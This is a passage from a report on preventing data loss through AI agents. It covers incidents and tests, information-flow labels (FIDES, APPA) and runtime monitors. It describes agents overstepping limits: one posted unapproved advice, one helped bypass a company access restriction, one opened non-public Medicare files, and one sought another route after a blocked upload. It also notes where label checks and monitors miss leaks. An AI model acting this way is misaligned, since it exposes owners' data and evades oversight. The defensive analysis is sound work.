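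An agent can also contribute to a loss without reading anything privileged. In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted advice on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and this exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relies on a report in The Information, says the exposure lasted more than two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* says it lasted nearly two. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and carried out a security review. It confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled".

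This was data loss as defined here because the data became available to people who were not entitled to them, although Meta's statement may mean that none of those engineers misused them. The case is unusual because the agent seems to have had no privileged data in its context, and its post did not contain any. A change that an employee made afterwards exposed the data. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach". A monitor that covered only sessions with privileged data would therefore have missed this one. Requiring approval for the agent's post or checking the employee's change could have prevented the loss.

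### Misuse by the user

An employee who wants to steal data can have an agent collect it. DTEX, a firm that sells software for detecting insider threats, simulated this twice and described the simulations in *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* (June 2026). In both, a tester used a phone to send instructions to Claude Cowork on an office computer.

In DTEX's first simulation, the agent used the user's existing login to read sales information in Salesforce, a customer database, and then pasted a summary into a draft email. The whole process took 24 minutes. In the second, the agent packed selected files into an archive and transferred them through Anthropic's programming interface, which took 10 minutes. Neither test involved an actual theft, and the first stopped at the draft. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* stresses that the tests exploited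 no software bug, and treats the findings as a problem of governance and visibility. DTEX recommends monitoring prompts, disabling browser extensions and limiting the credentials that an agent can use.

DTEX concludes that agents directed from a phone can find, collect and exfiltrate data, and cover their tracks, in under half an hour. Its two examples do not show all of this, since DTEX says it did not try to complete the full sequence of an insider theft. DTEX also gives no timing for a person working by hand, and anyone already logged in to Salesforce could probably paste a summary into an email in less than 24 minutes.

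More importantly, the test showed that the evidence of such a theft could be incomplete and misleading. DTEX's software could not record the prompts, because the tester had typed them on the phone. It did not directly record which files the agent read, and it attributed the archive to part of the operating system instead of to Cowork. The agent also acted under the user's account, so its actions were hard to distinguish from the user's. CyberScoop adds that, without a record of prompts, a company may be unable to tell whether an agent went wrong or followed someone's instructions. A dishonest employee could then blame the agent.

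NordLayer's second case involved a real employee who used an AI assistant at work. The company's approved connection for agents appeared to block access to its internal documentation. The employee asked the assistant whether a new access token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. TechRadar suggests the employee may simply have wanted convenience. If the employee was entitled to read the documentation, no unauthorised person saw it, but the agent still bypassed a restriction the company had placed on it. The only possible outside recipient was the company running the model.

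### Whether the model's provider counts as an outsider

The credentials in NordLayer's first case also went to an outside AI service. This was data loss only if the service was not entitled to them.

The term "data loss" is more useful if a provider counts as an outsider in some cases but not all. A provider is a separate company, and its staff or an intruder might read what it stores. The experiment with fake credentials described earlier showed that thieves do sometimes obtain secrets from prompts. If providers never counted as outsiders, an employee could paste the whole customer ledger into a free chatbot without causing data loss. But if they always did, any session using a hosted model would count as data loss as soon as it read privileged data, and Ana's price comparison would belong in the same category as a theft.

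Whether the provider may read the data depends on the set *S* of permitted readers, which the owner of the data decides. The provider belongs to *S* for the purpose of processing the ledger if Ana's employer has agreed to that, but not if Ana uses a private account without permission. Such use leaves a company with no data processing agreement and no documented policy on how long the provider keeps the data, according to a TechRadar opinion piece on unapproved AI tools.

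Permission also has to cover the particular kind of data. A company might let a provider process its source code but not its production passwords. McKerchar treats keeping credentials from the provider as a separate goal from keeping them from the software that runs the agent. That is sensible, because a model can review code without knowing a password. NordLayer's case was therefore data loss unless the company had agreed to share those passwords with the AI service, which seems unlikely.

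Data sent to a provider's servers may be available to people other than the provider. In the Cowork vulnerability, the files went to Anthropic's file service, but an outsider could have collected them from the receiving account. The archive in DTEX's second simulation also went to Anthropic. If an employee sent an archive there from a personal account, the files might still be in that account after the employee left the company. The recipients therefore include everyone who can open the account, and a company's approval of the provider does not extend to all of the provider's customers.

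### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Opening them was unauthorised access, regardless of what the agent did with them afterwards.

The incident was also data loss if anyone not entitled to the files could see their contents afterwards. The company running the model receives whatever the agent reads. Ana's employer owns the ledger, so it can permit its provider to read it. Neither OpenAI nor an OpenAI customer could give that permission for Medicare's files, so the incident was data loss if OpenAI's staff could read the contents in a log.

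On that reading, opening a file without permission will nearly always cause some data loss when the model runs on another company's servers. Distinguishing unauthorised access from data loss is still useful, because the system's owner needs to know how the agent got in after the first, and where the contents went and who still has a copy after the second. Data loss is also much less serious when a few engineers see a file in a log than when the file is published. The word "non-public" alone does not establish that a file contained anything about patients.

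### How often it happens

Calculating a rate of loss per session requires knowing how many sessions read privileged data in a given period and how many of those disclosed some of it. Two studies from 2026 cover injections and exposures, but neither contains these numbers.

Google's threat intelligence teams searched for prompt injections on public web pages, in a study that McKerchar dates to April 2026. They used Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion pages each month. They first searched for phrases common in prompt injections, then used Google's Gemini model to classify the text on the matching pages, and people checked the results. The phrase search alone would have been very misleading, because most of the pages it found were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection.

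Many of the injections that remained were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI agents off a website. Google found only a small number aimed at stealing data, and these were mostly unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives only the relative increase, so the number of extra pages could be small or large.

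Google's search had gaps that matter for office agents. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, so it would never have collected the private email used in EchoLeak or the private support ticket used in the ServiceNow test. Ana's assistant also gets much of its untrusted text by email. A search for common phrases will also miss a carefully disguised instruction, like the one in the EchoLeak email, so Google's method would tend to find cruder attacks.

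Even a complete count of hostile pages would not give a rate of theft. For a single session, the chance of theft by injection is

P(theft) = P(reads) × P(follows | reads) × P(data get out | follows),

where "reads" means that the agent takes in a planted instruction aimed at stealing data, and "follows" means that the model acts on it. Google's study bears only on the first factor. Even there, it counts pages without counting how many agents visit them. A million hostile pages that no agent opens are less dangerous than one on a supplier's website.

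The second study is a survey commissioned by BlackFog, a cybersecurity firm. According to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*, Sapio Research questioned 400 IT security decision-makers, half in the UK and half in the US, at companies with more than 500 employees. Sapio carried out the survey in September 2026, and BlackFog published the results on 4 November. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 47 per cent of respondents had experienced an exposure of sensitive data through an AI tool at their organisation. Of those, 77 per cent, or about 36 per cent of the whole sample, said that the company had approved at least one of the tools involved. Banning unapproved tools would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

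The survey counts a company with one exposure the same as a company with a thousand, so its results are compatible with very different rates of exposure per session. For example, if every company had run a thousand agent sessions, each with the same independent chance of an exposure, that chance would have to be about 1 in 1,600 for 47 per cent of companies to have had at least one. If every company had run a million sessions, the chance would have to be about 1 in 1.6 million.

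Respondents may also have defined exposure differently. Some may have counted any confidential text that an employee sent to an AI provider, while others counted only data that reached a stranger. The question covered AI tools in general, so many of the exposures could have come from chatbots. Only 48 per cent of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so some companies probably had exposures they did not know about. Unknown exposures are especially likely with agents, since 56 per cent said that autonomous agents fell outside their existing controls.

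Much larger figures have similar problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* reports that the security firm Zscaler detected over 410 million violations of data loss prevention rules related to ChatGPT during 2025. A violation means some data matched a rule, and one session can produce many matches. In a Microsoft survey, 32 per cent of organisations' data security incidents involved generative AI tools. That share could rise just because other kinds of incident became rarer.

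The closest thing to a rate comes from GitGuardian, which looks for passwords, keys and other secrets in published code. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed in public GitHub code in 2025. According to Endor Labs, 3.2 per cent of changes that developers made with Claude Code leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5 per cent. These are actual disclosures, because anyone can read public code.

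This rate is per commit (a saved set of changes), and a session can produce several commits or none. A commit also doesn't show whether the agent copied a leaked key from a file or the developer typed it in. The agent may not account for all of the difference between the two rates, since people who use Claude Code may work on projects that need more keys. Even the lower rate is more than one commit in a hundred, so accidental disclosure of credentials is common in public code, with or without an agent.

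## Labelling a session by what it has read

In many of the cases above, data left through an ordinary call, and no rule connected that call with what the agent had read earlier. A label is a tag that records who may read a piece of data and how much its source is trusted. To make the connection, software around the model can keep one label for the whole session, tighten it with each sensitive read, and check every outward call against it. The check works the same way whether the model is following a planted instruction or has misread an honest request.

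### Lattices and classified files

The method comes from the 1970s, when researchers wanted military computers to hold files of different classifications safely. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, described a system of security classes with a flow relation and a combining operator. *A* → *B* means that information in class *A* may flow into class *B*. *A* ⊕ *B* is the class of anything a program computes from one input in each class. If a program computes a value from inputs in classes *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and stores it in a place of class *B*, the flow is secure only if

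*A*₁ ⊕ *A*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *A*ₙ → *B*.

Denning showed that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a least upper bound. This is the lowest class into which both may flow. The operator ⊕ must return exactly that class, because a lower one would let an input flow somewhere it may not go, and a higher one would block flows that are allowed for each input separately. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A file that mixes medical and financial information has the class {medical, financial}, and its contents may flow only into places whose class includes both.

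The combined class does not depend on what the program does with its inputs. This suits language models, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the context shaped an answer. The answer therefore takes the class of the whole context.

Denning's model also gives a running process a class, which may depend on the classes of information the process has accessed. A session label is a class of this kind.

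A few years earlier, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation had worked out what a program may do once it has read something secret. UNC's computer science department summarises their two main rules as "no read up" and "no write down". Someone with a secret clearance may not read a top-secret file, and a program working at the secret level may not add to an unclassified one. The second rule applies even when the user may open both files. Without it, according to Michigan Tech's *Multilevel Security*, a process could copy top-secret information into an unclassified file, where people without clearance could see it.

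Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, simplified the rule by giving each program a current security level. The program may read files at or below that level and append to files at or above it. A file it both reads and changes must be exactly at that level. The system then makes one comparison for each new request instead of checking every file the program has open. Monitoring an agent becomes simpler in the same way, because a single label can represent everything the session has read.

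Bell's rules refuse a read that doesn't fit the program's current level, although the program can ask to change that level. Denning describes two other early systems, ADEPT-50 and Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, that allowed the read and raised the program's class, which could never fall again. Most label systems for agents work like these two. By Denning's account, ADEPT-50 had a serious flaw. It recorded a program's class accurately but didn't check it when the program wrote to an existing file of a lower class, so a program with top-secret clearance could copy top-secret data into an unclassified file.

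### Readers and trust

Costa and colleagues adapted these ideas to agents in FIDES, a research system they built at Microsoft. A FIDES label has two parts. The first is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources with reader sets *S*₁ and *S*₂, only people in both sets (*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂) may read the result, because anyone else lacks the right to read at least one of the sources.

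The second part is trust. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and any mixture of the two is untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer version that lists everyone who could have written the data. When data is combined, its label is the union of the lists, since any of those writers may have contributed to the result.

Software passes the labels on automatically, which is known as taint tracking. A tool attaches a label to its result, or a separate label to each field, so that an email's timestamp can count as trusted while its text does not. Let *L*ₜ be the session's label after step *t*, and *ℓ*ₜ the label of the result that arrives at that step. Then

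*L*ₜ = *L*ₜ₋₁ ⊔ *ℓ*ₜ,

where ⊔ plays the part of Denning's ⊕: it intersects the sets of readers and keeps the lower level of trust. Everything the model writes next carries the label *L*ₜ, even if it draws on only one line of one document.

Suppose Ana's assistant has project notes that the supplier is also allowed to read. Ana asks it to write to the supplier about the project, and while doing so it opens the customer ledger and an email that the supplier sent to Ana.

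| What enters the context | Who may read that item | Readers left in the session label | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Everyone | Everyone | Trusted |
| Project notes | Ana, Ben, supplier | Ana, Ben, supplier | Trusted |
| Customer ledger | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Trusted |
| Supplier's email | Ana, supplier | Ana | Untrusted |

After the second row, the assistant may email the supplier, who is among the permitted readers. After the third, it may not, because

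{Ana, Ben, supplier} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}.

The software refuses the email even if the draft contains only project notes, because it cannot tell that the model ignored the ledger. The label would be the same if the model had read the ledger before the notes.

The last row is more surprising because the assistant can no longer write to Ben either. He may read the ledger and the notes, but he was not a recipient of the supplier's email, and a message to him might quote it. This is the correct result under the rule, although Ana would probably forward him the email without hesitation.

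### The two policies

Costa and colleagues propose two basic policies for checking a call against these labels. The first, on consequential actions, allows a consequential call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The company decides which tools are consequential. In the researchers' tests, they included tools for deleting files, sending money and changing a password. The second, on confidentiality, is the earlier rule that everyone who can read a channel must be a permitted reader (*R* ⊆ *S*), with *S* now taken from the label.

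The confidentiality policy limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. A planted instruction in the supplier's email could still steer the assistant, but the assistant couldn't send ledger data to the supplier. In the ServiceNow test, the protected ticket's label would have excluded Costello's account, so the policy would have stopped the agent from copying the ticket's contents into one he could read. EchoLeak is harder to contain because the data left through a displayed reply, which the basic design of FIDES does not check.

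If the policy on consequential actions is the only one in force, an agent in a trusted session may send anything to anyone. Costa and colleagues accept this in some settings because, they argue, a disclosure from a trusted context "can be assumed to be intentional". That assumption is reasonable for theft, since no outsider has had a chance to plant an instruction, but poor for accidents. For example, everything in Ana's session is trusted after the third row of the table, but an email that gave the supplier a customer's price would still be a mistake.

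This matters because the researchers' tests used a mixed policy, which allowed an email if it satisfied the confidentiality policy or if the session was trusted. Under that policy, the assistant could read the ledger and then send its data to the supplier. The software would block this only after the supplier's email had made the session untrusted. The mixed policy suits a company that worries mainly about injection. To prevent accidental loss as well, a company has to enforce the confidentiality policy in trusted sessions, which will block some emails its staff meant to send.

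The confidentiality check used in the tests also blocked any outgoing message that contained a link from an untrusted source, because data can leave in the web request when someone opens the link.

### A sensitivity level that can only rise

A company can enforce a simpler version of the same idea without recording who may read each document. Microsoft's *DLP with Attribute Ratchets*, a data loss prevention (DLP) tutorial for its Agent Governance Toolkit, gives each session a sensitivity attribute with four levels: public, internal, confidential and restricted. The attribute starts at public and can rise but not fall during the session.

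In the tutorial's short simulated session, the agent reads a public document, and the level stays the same. It then reads a confidential report, and the program raises the level to confidential. When the agent tries to send an email, a rule denies the call. The program next tries to set the level back to public, which the toolkit blocks, and then raises it to restricted, which the toolkit allows. At the end of the session, a reset command returns the level to public for the next user.

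If Ana's company classed the ledger as confidential, this policy would stop the email to the supplier. It would also stop an email to Ben, who is allowed to read the whole ledger, because the rule depends only on the session's level and the type of action. A level records how sensitive the session has become, while a set of readers also records who may still receive its output. Levels are easier to maintain, and the difference hardly matters for a session that only needs to answer its own user.

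The sample policy has gaps that a company should close before copying it. It allows any action that no rule mentions, so an agent that has read a confidential report could probably still put the report's contents into a web request. It also denies exports only at the restricted level, so the same agent could export the report. These gaps resemble the one in ADEPT-50, where the record was right but an exit had no check. A policy that denies unlisted actions by default would be safer, though staff would have to list every tool the agent needs.

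When the application resets the attribute, it also has to clear the model's context, which is a separate operation. If it resets the attribute but continues the old conversation, the session counts as public even though the ledger is still in the context.

### Calls that read and send at once

The checks described so far compare each call with the session's label before that call. This works when one call reads the data and a later one sends it. In *APPA*, a paper on the Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra system for controlling agents' tool calls, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) point out that it fails when a single tool does both. Their example is a tool called share_legal_packet, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside recipient in one operation.

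Suppose Ana's assistant has read only the project notes when it calls such a tool. The permitted readers are still Ana, Ben and the supplier, so an email to the supplier passes the check. The tool then reads the ledger and emails it to the supplier. The software correctly tightens the label to {Ana, Ben}, but only after the ledger has been sent.

APPA avoids this by judging the call by the label it would produce. If *L* is the current label and *d* is the label that the tool's description gives for its output, the software checks the recipients against *L* ⊔ *d*. (Kravchenko and colleagues write the formula with the opposite sign, because their ordering runs the other way.) In the example,

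{Ana, Ben, supplier} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben},

and the software refuses the call before anyone reads or sends anything. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no check based only on the earlier label can catch every such case. Microsoft's sample policy would miss this one for the same reason. So would the basic loop in FIDES, which checks the labels of a call and its arguments first and adds the label of whatever the tool reads afterwards, although a company could write a special policy for a tool that it knew to be dangerous.

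APPA also checks what a tool actually returns before adding it to the model's context, in case the result is more sensitive than the description indicated. This protects later calls but cannot recall an email the tool has already sent. Protection against a tool that both reads and sends therefore depends on an accurate description, which Kravchenko and colleagues state that they assume. If a tool's developer has a reason to hide what it does, as with the OpenClaw add-on, the company needs to write the description itself. A company can also avoid the problem by splitting a read-and-send tool into one that reads and one that sends.

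### What the labels guarantee

FIDES formally guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two possible states of all the stored data look the same to an outsider, for example because they differ only in the ledger's figures. Explicit secrecy requires that the two states still look the same to the outsider after the agent makes exactly the same sequence of calls in each.

In the phrase "exactly the same calls", Costa and colleagues treat a call's arguments as fixed parts of the sequence. Strictly speaking, their definition therefore covers data that the tools move, but not figures the model has retyped into an email. The label check stops the retyped figures, because everything the model writes carries the label of its whole context. Together, the definition and the check rule out direct copying of the ledger to people outside *S*, provided the labels are right and the company enforces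 the confidentiality policy on every outward call.

They do not rule out inference from the agent's choices. Suppose Ana's assistant has a tool that orders the usual stock from the supplier and takes no arguments. Ana tells the assistant to check the ledger and place the order if the largest customer has paid. The order contains nothing from the ledger, and the confidentiality policy has no argument to check. But if the supplier knows about this condition, it can tell whether the customer has paid by whether the order arrives.

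Denning called this an implicit flow. In the statement "if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0", information about *a* reaches *b* whether or not the program carries out the assignment, as long as *b* was not already 0. When no attacker is steering the agent, a choice of this kind usually reveals very little. A yes-or-no action carries at most one bit, and *k* of them carry at most *k* bits. An attacker who could steer the agent through many visible choices could learn more. Fourteen yes-or-no choices would be enough to identify a four-digit PIN, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and there are 10,000 PINs. The policy on consequential actions makes this much harder because it blocks those actions once untrusted text has entered the context, but it covers only the tools the company has listed as consequential.

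Refusals can also leak information. Denning warned that a program could attempt forbidden operations so that the record of failures encoded a secret. Costa and colleagues also leave out side channels such as the timing of calls and the length of network messages.

Non-interference is a stronger property that covers implicit flows. It requires that outsiders see the same thing whatever the ledger contains, even if different figures would have led the agent to make different calls. In an ordinary program, an analyst can sometimes show that a later step does not depend on a secret. But a language model chooses each step based on its entire context, so any choice it makes after the ledger enters the context might depend on the ledger. According to Costa and colleagues, enforcing non-interference would essentially mean forbidding every call that outsiders can observe once the agent has made a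 call that may read secret data. Ana's assistant could not order stock or accept a meeting with the supplier after opening the ledger, even if the ledger had nothing to do with either. For most office work, preventing outsiders from inferring a few bits of secret data does not justify that restriction. It may be justified in a session that handles a merger or a criminal investigation, where even the fact that someone has booked a meeting can be secret.

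As a compromise, some systems have the model write out its whole plan before it reads anything. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes a complete plan in a restricted language, with every branch visible. Software then traces labels through the plan's conditions as well as its data, and rejects unsafe plans before any tool runs. This analysis could detect that Ana's stock order depends on the ledger. Denning had proposed a similar analysis for ordinary programs, after finding that systems which updated security classes only at run time missed flows through steps that never ran. The method doesn't work for an agent that decides each step as it goes, because there is no complete plan to analyse.

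SPA's label checks lowered the agent's completion rate on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. On a version in which tasks build on earlier requests, the rate fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to the trust checks, which rejected plans that passed text from outside to more sensitive actions. The figures therefore don't measure how much tracking implicit flows of secret data lowers the completion rate.

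### Missing and wrong labels

Everything above assumes that each document has a correct label, but few companies have labelled all their documents, so software has to infer many of the labels. Costa and colleagues treated only an email's sender and recipients as its readers, and acknowledged that someone may have shared it more widely. That error only blocks a few legitimate messages. A label that lists too many readers is worse, because the software will approve disclosures it should block. If Ben moves to another department and the ledger's label still includes him, the assistant may send him customer prices.

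FIDES treats the user's request as trusted and public unless the developer chooses another label. If Ana pastes ten lines of the ledger into her request, they enter the session as public text, and the assistant is allowed to send them to anyone. A company could avoid this by labelling her requests {Ana} by default, but then the assistant could not write to anyone else without an exception.

Trust labels raise a similar difficulty. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in their test set used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it has to decide in advance whether, say, the comments in a spreadsheet could come from an outsider. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection filter has scanned it. That would save a lot of work, but the guarantee would then depend on how reliably the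 filter catches injections.

A combined label can also be wrong when every individual label is right. Suppose Carl may read a list of staff names and a separate list of their salaries, in the same order but without names. The intersection rule lets him read a document that joins the two, which tells him what each colleague earns. Denning used names and salaries as an example of data for which a system can control access to the pairs separately from access to each list. FIDES labels could keep the pairs from Carl only if someone had foreseen the combination and excluded him from one of the lists.

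Tools without label information are a more common problem, particularly when a company connects tools from many makers. Microsoft's tutorial sets the sensitivity level from what the tool reports about a document. If the tool reports nothing, the level doesn't rise, and a session that has read the payroll may still count as public. Giving the output of every unlabelled tool the highest sensitivity level would be safe, but a single call to one could then block most of the session's later work.

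Kravchenko and colleagues propose a compromise in which APPA records the output of an unlabelled tool as "unknown". This means that somebody still has to decide the label, not that the data fall between trusted and untrusted. The agent can go on working with the data. When a later call depends on who may read them, APPA runs a conversion routine that the company has approved in advance and that may assign a label only up to a fixed limit. If no routine applies, APPA refuses the call. A company can therefore start using the system before it has described all its tools, and can concentrate on those whose output people want to send somewhere. The check still depends on the routines labelling data correctly. A routine that wrongly classed payroll data as public would defeat it, unless the routine's limit ruled out that label.

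### Labels that keep tightening

Even with perfect labels, restrictions accumulate until they block harmless work, because a session's label can only become stricter. Researchers call this label creep. After Ana's session had read three ordinary documents, its label permitted no reader except Ana.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that the label can tighten at most *u* + *v* − 1 times, where *u* is the number of possible readers and *v* is the number of trust levels. For Ana, Ben, the supplier and two trust levels, the limit is four. After that the label stays the same, but by then the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone. They also prove that further reading cannot unblock a refused call, because if the supplier is not in *S*, it is not in *S* ∩ *S*′ for any *S*′. Looking for more information after a refusal therefore doesn't help, and may tighten the label further. APPA tries to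 prevent this by asking the agent to accept the tighter label explicitly before it makes a call that would tighten it.

The share of a session's calls that carry the stricter label depends on when the session first reads privileged data. If *b* of its *n* calls read privileged data, at random points, the first of these is on average call number (*n* + 1)/(*b* + 1), and that call and every later one carry the label. In a session of 20 calls, an average of 52.5 per cent carry the label if one call reads privileged data, and 84 per cent if four do. An agent's reads may not be random, though. If it reads privileged data only in the last of the 20 calls, 5 per cent carry the label.

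Splitting the work between several agents should help, since each keeps its own context and label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps. They simulated more than 9,000 random tasks of 4 to 20 tool calls each, without using a language model. Each simulated agent took on the strictest label of anything it read or passed along. They then calculated the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

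The way the agents were connected affected how many calls were labelled. In a group of five agents with four sensitive calls per task, a star-shaped arrangement, in which all messages pass through one coordinator, labelled about 5 percentage points more calls than an ideal arrangement would. A ring labelled about 3 points more. There was no excess when every agent could write directly to every other, because no agent had to handle data on another's behalf. Across nine arrangements, the proportion of possible direct links that existed had a rank correlation of −0.96 with the excess. But a fully connected network is harder to monitor, because it has 10 links with 5 agents and 190 with 20.

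Gregory and colleagues also found that giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the loss in every arrangement. For Ana's company, this would mean one agent reads the ledger and another deals with suppliers. No design removed the problem, because even in the ideal arrangement, calls that used sensitive results still carried the label.

The simulation probably overstates the practical harm because it counts every call that carries the sensitive label as a loss. A real system would allow many of these calls, such as the assistant sending a ledger summary to Ben. The random tasks may also differ from office work, in which people tend to use related documents together. The study is better evidence of which arrangements spread labels faster than of how much work a company would lose.

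More precise tracking would address the cause. If software could establish that a draft used only the project notes, the draft would not need the ledger's label. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this an open challenge for language models, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) raises the question of which parts of a context should have their own labels, since a model processes the whole context as one stream. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies the messages that influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The second step matters because the model writes the new answer without the ledger in its context.

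*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs actually flowed into each tool call and keeps only their labels. On an agent using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9 per cent of episodes. This is useful progress, but a miss can remove a necessary label and lead the software to approve a call it should have refused. At that rate, a company running 1,000 similar sessions a day would expect about 39 with a miss. Many would be harmless, because the session would make no outward call that depended on the missing label. Estimated labels could be good enough for internal memos, but for passwords and payroll the cautious rule seems worth its drawbacks.

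A company that keeps the cautious rule needs other ways to get work done. It can store sensitive results in hidden variables, have a separate child branch of the session read them, or let an authorised person approve an exception for a particular message. More simply, Ana can start a new session, give the assistant only the project notes, and have it write to the supplier.

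## Monitoring a session while it runs

Label checks block some harmless messages, and they can let a disclosure through when a label is wrong. A monitor can use more evidence than the label, including the task, the recipient and the wording of the message. It is software outside the model that receives each tool call before it runs and each result before the model sees it. It keeps session state, a record of what has happened earlier in the session, and chooses a response to each call. Judgements based on the extra evidence are sometimes wrong, so a company has to weigh missed leaks against interrupted work.

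### Five responses

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can allow a planned action, ask the user, send the plan back for revision, or block the action. A company also needs the monitor to be able to end the session when the agent should not continue at all.

| Response | What happens | Example in Ana's session |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The software runs the call | The assistant opens the public price list |
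| Ask | The software holds the call until an authorised person decides | The assistant wants to send the supplier a summary that it wrote after reading the ledger |
| Send back for revision | The agent receives a reason and may propose another call | The draft names a customer, which the task does not require |
| Block | The call does not run, but the session continues | The assistant tries to save ledger lines in a public folder |
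| End the session | The software stops the agent and withdraws its access | After two refusals, the assistant tries to send the same lines through a third tool |

After an action is revised or blocked, the agent can still look for another way to get the data out of the session, as Claude did when its upload to an internal drive failed, so a monitor should count refused actions. According to samsen-knowledge, a set of online notes, Claude Code's auto mode requires a person to review the session after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total.

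Permission prompts work only if users read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts probably concerned safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

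Hyrax provides better evidence from a direct test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent) and the auto mode classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). The human rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the classifier, so it has an interest in that comparison, but the decline over a session is hard to explain without fatigue. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them, so they seem to read plans more carefully than prompts. A company should ask for approval rarely, and about something a person can judge, such as a complete email with its list of recipients.

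### From the declared task to the close

Before the session starts, Ana states the task. The software records which tools the assistant may use, which data the task should require and who may receive the result. For her price comparison, the data are the price list and the ledger, and the recipient is the supplier. The monitor can refuse to start a session whose tools go far beyond the task, such as one that could also open the payroll. Auto mode has a similar step, in which a company can list the web domains, code organisations and cloud storage that count as internal, according to the technology blog gu-log (2026). By default, only the current code repository counts as internal.

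A monitor can compare later calls with the task the user declared. This is less useful against a dishonest user, who can declare a task that fits the theft. It is also less useful when the task is broad, since almost any call is consistent with "help me with my email".

At each privileged read, the monitor records which document the agent is trying to open, who may read it and whether the task calls for it. An unexpected read is a reason to ask before the document enters the context, because nobody can reliably remove it afterwards. Asking then could have stopped the theft in the delivery session described earlier.

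The monitor should also inspect what a tool returns, because an ordinary email may quote a confidential ledger. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a monitor that does this. The company first registers its sensitive records, with their owners and permitted recipients. FlowSeal then compares every tool result with these records and adds any match to a list for the session.

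Between the read and the send, the agent may summarise the ledger, save notes or pass work to a second agent. FlowSeal registers a summary as a new protected record, and a recipient needs permission for every source used in it. The monitor should also record events that make a later send more suspicious, such as a refused call, untrusted text entering the session, or the agent packing files into an archive. After such an event, the monitor can require approval for each outward call instead of blocking anything.

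At each outward call, the monitor records the tool, the full content and everyone who can read the destination, and it must decide whether to allow the call before the software runs it. An approval should cover only that content and those recipients, so if Ana approves a draft and the assistant then changes it, she should have to approve it again. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for payments, where an approval would apply to one payee and one amount. One of the paper's sample policies accepts a person's consent to an export for only 24 hours.

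At the end of a session, the monitor looks for data that could still leave later in a draft, a scheduled message, a shared file or a note in long-term memory. DTEX's first simulated theft, for example, stopped at a draft email. The software then withdraws the session's credentials and clears its state and context.

It keeps the record of events, which investigators will need if a leak comes to light. Kekatos and colleagues list twelve fields that each event should have:

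- the time, the actor, the tool and the action
- the object, the recipient and the source of the data
- the approval and the session it belongs to
- the state before and after the action
- how far the company trusts the system involved

The software running the agent can record all of these when it makes the call, which is much easier than working them out later.

### What a monitor examines

A monitor can examine individual calls, the sequence of calls, the content of messages, or the reasons the model gives for its actions.

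| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | An access key in a web request | A normal-looking request made after the agent has read the ledger |
| Sequence with session state | A privileged read followed by a send | Whether the message actually contains privileged data |
| Content | A customer's price in different words | A fact that the agent gives away by an action, such as placing an order |
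| Stated reasoning | A plan to get around a refusal | A mistake that the model does not notice, or an intention that it does not write down |

NEXUS did little better than chance on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues' figures imply that it flagged about 70 per cent of the harmful tasks and 68 per cent of the harmless ones. They did not give NEXUS the text of the requests, and harmful and harmless tasks often used the same tools. A monitor can't use tool calls alone to distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones when they differ only in purpose.

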